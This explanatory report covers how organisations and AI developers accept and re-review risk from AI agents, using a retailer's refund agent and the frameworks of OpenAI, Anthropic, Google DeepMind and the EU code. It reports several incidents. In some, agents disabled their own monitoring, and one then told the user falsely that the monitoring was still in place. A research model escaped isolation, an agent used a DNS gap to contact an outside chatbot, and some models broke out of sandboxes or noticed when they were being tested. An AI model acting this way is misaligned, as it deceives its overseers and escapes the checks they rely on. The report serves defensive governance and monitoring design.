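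### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI published two further cases in October 2026, both from internal coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), which quotes the company's report, an agent making a repair on 3 October switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages during a different task. OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring to match an example, then told the user that it had not removed it.

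Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

ABC News reports that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The agents may have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, which OpenAI calls potentially "benign", or they may have some tendency to evade monitoring, which the company is developing tests for. The cause matters a great deal for training future models, but an organisation that deploys an agent can protect itself before the cause is known. Under either explanation, the agent could weaken the monitoring because it had permission to change it.

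Monitoring therefore has to be outside the agent's permissions. The refund agent's login should give it no access to the log's settings, the alert rules, the list of people who receive alerts, the payment system's count of refunds or the alarm for missing test events. Then the agent can't silence the monitoring, whether through a misunderstanding or because an attacker told it to.

A coding agent is harder to separate from its monitoring, because the monitoring is often part of the code the agent edits. Its owner can require a person to approve any change to those files, and can set the system that launches software to refuse any program that isn't sending monitoring events. That check would also catch cases where someone forgot to turn monitoring on. The owner should give no weight to an agent's statement that the monitor is still in place, as the second case shows.

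### What sends an approved agent back

The approval record lists the changes that need a new decision. Each trigger undermines a different part of the original case, so the retailer does not have to repeat every test each time:

| Trigger | What may no longer be true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The tests describe how the agent decides | Repeat the 1,000 test requests and the attack tests before switching |
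| New tool | The list of possible effects is complete | Rate the agent again before connecting the tool |
| Wider group of users | Live requests resemble the test requests | Test requests from the new group, then run a pilot |
| Changed data | The agent sees only what it should, and the information is current | Test access and remove outdated documents |
| Repeated near misses | Faults are as rare as the rating assumes | Find the cause and estimate the likelihood again |
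| Failed logging | Someone would have noticed a fault | Pause, compare totals, recheck the refunds from the gap |
| Expiry | Any of the assumptions in the record | Hold a full renewal review |

With the first three triggers, the review usually comes before the change. But a supplier may replace a model without asking, so the retailer's software should pause the agent when the model's version name differs from the one in the record.

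A change in the data an agent uses is easy to overlook because the agent itself stays the same. IMDA describes an agent from Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, that answers security questionnaires by searching a client's documents. In early development, it gave inaccurate answers when the collection contained expired versions of the same document. The refund agent could make the same mistake if someone added a new refund policy without removing the old one.

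New data can also reach people who should not see it. City Developments, a property company, had the consultancy Knovel test for this in an internal agent. The tests covered seven accounts and four areas of the business. The testers used restricted accounts to ask the agent indirect questions about areas those accounts were not authorised to see, and compared the replies with those that authorised users received. The retailer could repeat a small version of this test whenever it connects a new data source.

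A near miss, in which a safeguard stops the harm, can be reason enough to review an agent again. Suppose the retailer starts scanning notices before they go out, and the scan blocks three in a month because they contain someone else's address. If the scan catches only half of such notices, about three more probably went out. The agent should go back for review, even though the head of customer service may cite the three blocked notices as proof that the safeguards work.

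### Small updates

The committee needs to review some changes to the agent's instructions, because the agent could otherwise gradually become a different agent. But if it reviewed every change of wording, it would soon approve them without reading. In addition to light and full reviews, IMDA calls for an immediate new risk assessment when a critical change affects high-stakes decisions, but the team still has to decide which changes are minor.

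The retailer can let the team make an update without the committee if the update adds no tool, data, users or permissions, leaves every limit in place, and hardly changes the agent's decisions on the 1,000 test requests. Because the agent may decide a few borderline cases differently from one run to the next, the team should first run the approved version twice on these requests and count the differences. An update that changes many more decisions than that count goes to the committee.

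Each new version of the instructions should be compared with version 7, the one the committee approved, so that small changes don't accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each of ten updates changes four decisions in 1,000. Each update looks trivial compared with the previous version, but together they could change 40 decisions, or 4%, which is eight times the error rate the operations director accepted.

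This test can't detect new permissions, because the old requests give the agent no reason to use them. So the retailer should also have software compare the agent's actual tools, credentials and limits with the approval record, preferably every night. If an engineer gives the agent access to loyalty points for a trial and forgets to remove it, someone will find out the next morning.

### Loosening conditions

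Good results can justify fewer conditions. Monitoring costs money, and people who review too many harmless cases stop paying attention. GovTech accepted this when it gave tired developers the option of a sandbox, which replaced some human approvals with a limit on where the agent's commands could run. Conditions that can only become stricter also give teams a reason to hide small problems.

A good record makes people want to loosen the conditions on an agent, but it also makes them judge the agent less carefully. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable in the past. The evidence for loosening a condition has to be about what would happen without it. Six months of correct refunds under a £50 cap, for example, are very little evidence of how the agent would handle a £400 claim.

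Suppose the head of customer service makes two requests at the June renewal. First, she wants clerks to recheck 100 refunds a week instead of 200, which would save £100 a week. Each error they find would then represent 20 errors, so the threshold for an investigation has to fall from three errors to two. If the true error rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the clerks would reach the threshold in about 60% of weeks, compared with 76% now. On average, the retailer would notice the rise about two and a half days later, which would cost it roughly £220. The weekly saving is worth that if such rises are rare. Before agreeing, the director should use planted errors to check that the clerks read carefully. He should also consider that the clerks would see fewer notices with leaked details.

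Second, she wants to raise the cap to £100. Staff currently handle all claims between £50 and £100, say 25 a week. The retailer could have the agent decide these claims too, without paying any on its decision, and compare its decisions with the staff's. Over the 24 weeks of the approval, that would give 600 comparisons. If the agent never approved a claim that staff rightly refused, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 0.5%. At £100 each, these errors would add at most £12.50 a week to the expected loss.

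The trial could not show how dishonest customers would behave once they learned that software pays larger claims. The director could therefore approve the higher cap for two months and keep the daily limit, with the cap returning to £50 automatically unless he renews the approval. He should not raise the cap and halve the sample of refunds that clerks check in the same month, because they would be checking fewer refunds just when mistakes could be larger. If the team never ran the comparison, he has no evidence for the higher cap, even if the agent has a good record on smaller claims.

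## How AI developers accept residual risk in their own models

The refund agent runs on a model the retailer bought from a developer, which accepted some risk before selling it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish parts of these decisions, and their risk ratings can look like the retailer's own. The head of customer service might read that a model's risk is "low" and copy the word into her case for the committee.

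She would be mixing two scales of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law. The severe harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The refund agent's worst possible week would cost £100,000, thousands of times less. Even if the agent paid every false claim, a rating on OpenAI's scale would not change.

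A risk that a developer rates "low" can also be bigger than one that a retailer rates "high". If a developer puts the chance of a $1 billion incident at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, roughly seven times what the retailer expects to lose on wrong refunds.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI divides the work much as the retailer does. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to Tech Monitor, that committee can delay a release if safety concerns remain. Unlike the retailer's advisers, OpenAI's are leaders of the business that wants to release the model.

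OpenAI's framework starts with tiers that describe what a model can do. In the top tier for cyber attacks, for example, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The tiers therefore come closer to describing inherent risk than residual risk. OpenAI then judges whether its safeguards bring the residual risk within "acceptable levels", and deploys the model only if they do. The framework gives no maximum probability for a severe incident, so an auditor could check that OpenAI had written a justification but could not compare the risk with a limit like the £500 a week that the retailer's analyst used.

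OpenAI builds some caution into its assessments of models. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the abilities a model shows in testing as a minimum, because users may find better ways to draw them out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

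The written justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These are a developer's version of re-approval triggers. For models under the EU's rules, further training, a riskier integration or a serious incident can each require OpenAI to assess the risk again. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, among other reasons, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception seems too generous, since customers may keep using the old model long after the new one is released.

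In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. With a tier 3 model, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but they imply that approval with monitoring becomes less defensible as models become more capable, because it depends on a monitor that the model cannot evade.

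### Reviews at three stages

On 18 November 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, after one of its research models had escaped isolation in July and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the arrangements in detail. OpenAI now separates three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next:

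| Stage | What the model does | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Trains and takes tests in isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| **Staff use** | Helps employees with real work; can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| **Release** | Works for the public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

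OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself, so it relies mostly on isolation during research. To test the isolation, it regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

OpenAI describes giving its staff access to a new model as a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the company's own systems. Many other businesses treat internal use as the safe phase before customers get access. Before staff can use the model, OpenAI replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves, and tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI monitors all its output, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

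The retailer could apply the same reasoning to its IT help desk. An agent that resets employees' passwords doesn't deal with customers, but it may have more dangerous permissions than the refund agent.

### The September pause and the 35-second halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a gap in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

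The monitoring worked well, but staff were slow to decide. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had described a stricter rule the month before, under which the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff should pause the run at once if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Two and a half hours appears to break that rule, unless the people checking believed for a while that nothing was wrong.

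OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping work across its research computers. According to *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts where the company's computers generate the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. It also halts output if the system itself breaks down. The delay occurs because the computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

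A fast halt shortens only the last part of the exposure window. If wrong refunds went out at £500 a minute with no daily cap, the retailer would lose about £290 during a 35-second halt and £75,000 during two and a half hours of checking. The retailer would gain much more from the rule about unresolved alarms than from a faster switch.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have used them for years. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices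 and investigations of misbehaviour.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Someone told that an OpenAI model "has a safety case" would therefore need to ask what the document contains.

The refund agent is simple enough for a useful safety case. The main claim might be that the agent shows customers only their own orders. The argument would be that the matching software opens one customer's account and that staff handle every account that clerks have merged. The evidence for the second point is a list of merged accounts. A case written this way would have made it obvious that the agent's safety in March depended on a list from January. The approval record contained the same facts but did not connect the age of the list to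 the claim.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic publishes its evidence in periodic Risk Reports and in system cards, the technical documents released with its models.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes current capabilities, behaviour and safeguards for each type of risk, then gives an overall risk level. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it covers events only up to 15 July, which is a long gap at the current pace of development. The report also covers an unreleased model that did better than Anthropic's public models on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, so a developer may have to accept risk from a model that no customer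 will ever use.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its Mythos Preview model, shows what kinds of evidence go into such a judgement. Anthropic looked at how people use the model, experience with earlier models, and monitoring of the training process. It also examined capabilities that could help a model get away with harmful behaviour, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing it down. Evidence about these capabilities is useful even when nobody knows the model's intentions, because a model that cannot hide a harmful plan is less dangerous even if it has one.

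Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its attack testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. A deployer should check its own evidence for the same gap. For example, testing the scan of the refund agent's notices would not show whether the duty manager receives the alert.

The rating has risen over the year. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 "very low", although the system card's summary said "low" until a correction on 25 June. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In November it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

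In one test from that assessment, the testers deliberately left openings in the model's sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because of those openings, the 3.1% rate is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary work.

The model that did so in 39% of scenarios has a "very low" risk rating, while its much better-behaved successor has a higher one, "low". The rating concerns catastrophic harm and takes account of how much Anthropic doubts its own evidence, which helps explain the order. A deployer therefore cannot use the rating to compare how well two models respect limits, and the percentages would be far more useful for that.

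Even the percentages may be too favourable, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

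As a hypothetical example, suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the testers will see a failure rate of about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of live cases, the live failure rate will be about 18%. But a model can also notice a test without behaving any differently, in which case the test and live rates could be the same. The testers cannot tell from the overall test result which situation they are in.

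The retailer is better placed to measure live behaviour directly than Anthropic was before release, because its clerks recheck a sample of the refunds that the agent made for real customers. A developer has to decide about catastrophic behaviour before it happens, so it depends much more on tests.

### Google DeepMind and the EU's code

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the developers write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release.

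The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to defining in advance what makes a systemic risk acceptable, adding a safety margin, and proceeding only if the risks meet those criteria. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as the public summary of how the company does this.

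| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is accepted** | Residual risk of severe harm | Risk of catastrophic harm, by type | Risk from a model at a critical capability level | Systemic risk that meets the developer's criteria |
| **By whom** | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | An internal governance body | The developer |
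| **On what evidence** | Capability tests, expert attacks, overall judgement | Behaviour and capability tests, training records, earlier models | Early-warning tests and a safety case | Tests and risk modelling |
| **With what monitoring** | Most use of its frontier models, and all internal use with tools | Training, use and reported incidents | Review of the safeguards after release | Monitoring after release |
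| **What would reverse it** | A change that undermines the written justification | New evidence, such as the incidents that raised the rating | Evidence that undermines the safety case | Risks that no longer meet the criteria |

The code makes it harder for a developer to adjust its standard after seeing the results, but the developer still chooses the standard. At the retailer, the board sets the tolerance and the operations director applies it. Under the code, no outside body has the board's role of deciding how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, although most of the people who would suffer the harm have no connection to the developer.

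### The objection to self-assessment

The most prominent recent criticism came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which organised a statement on 18 November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

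They also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In an approval record, this would amount to keeping the monitoring but removing a response promised in advance. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it would be deciding when a pause would hurt the company most, with a share sale approaching and competitors close behind.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. This is a serious argument for a developer, but it doesn't excuse a deployer, because switching off the retailer's refund agent would not lead a rival's agent to send out the customers' addresses instead.

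Anthropic gave another defence in August, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. This may be true, but critics would have to trust the kind of self-assessment they object to. The position is also in tension with the Risk Report of the same month, in which Anthropic was less certain about alignment risk than before.

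OpenAI stopped work in August and again in September, and it decided for itself when each pause should end. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, which OpenAI says it will not pass on to customers. However, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

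Outside assessment is the obvious check on developers who accept risk in their own models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

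OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but access to staff matters a great deal in a review. The retailer's committee learned about merged accounts because its security lead knew how clerks worked. An outside assessor given a list of approved contacts could easily have missed them.

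The assessors might satisfy the bank supervisors' demand for expertise and independence, but OpenAI's leadership keeps the final decision. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before deployment. Until such institutions can require changes, a developer's rating of "low" risk is best read as an informed opinion from a company that benefits if the rating is right.

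### What a deployer can copy

The easiest practice for the retailer to copy is writing a justification that includes the conditions under which it fails. Like OpenAI, the retailer already assumes the worst when nobody can rule it out, since its duty manager stops the agent even if she is unsure about a leaked notice.

The rule on unresolved alarms needs shorter time limits for runaway refunds. The retailer might give the duty manager five minutes to show that an alarm is false before the software pauses payments.

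A small company can build a simple version of Control Room too. The payment system could accept the agent's requests only while the agent holds a permission that expires after 30 seconds unless a separate program renews it. The duty manager stops the agent by stopping the renewals. If the separate program crashes, the permission expires and the payments stop, which is safer than relying on a switch that has to work when someone needs it. The retailer would have to accept that an ordinary software fault could occasionally delay refunds.

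OpenAI also lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure. If people disagree about disclosing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. A similar rule at the retailer would let a clerk who noticed a leaked address report it directly to the security lead, without first persuading a manager whose department benefits from the agent.

Other practices need access that a deployer lacks. The retailer cannot inspect how the supplier trained the model, test a version without its safeguards, or study its internal workings. It sees only its own customers' activity, while the supplier can compare many accounts and notice the same attack hitting several companies. It may not see the model's full reasoning either. It depends on the supplier's documents and whatever outside assessors can publish for all of this information.

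The retailer can at least treat each of those documents as evidence about a particular model version and period. A system card for Mythos 5 does not describe Mythos 5.2, and a report that stops in July cannot include an incident in September. The retailer could also add a rule to its approval record that if the supplier raises its own risk rating or discloses a serious incident with the model, the risk owner must find out within a week whether the cause could affect refunds.
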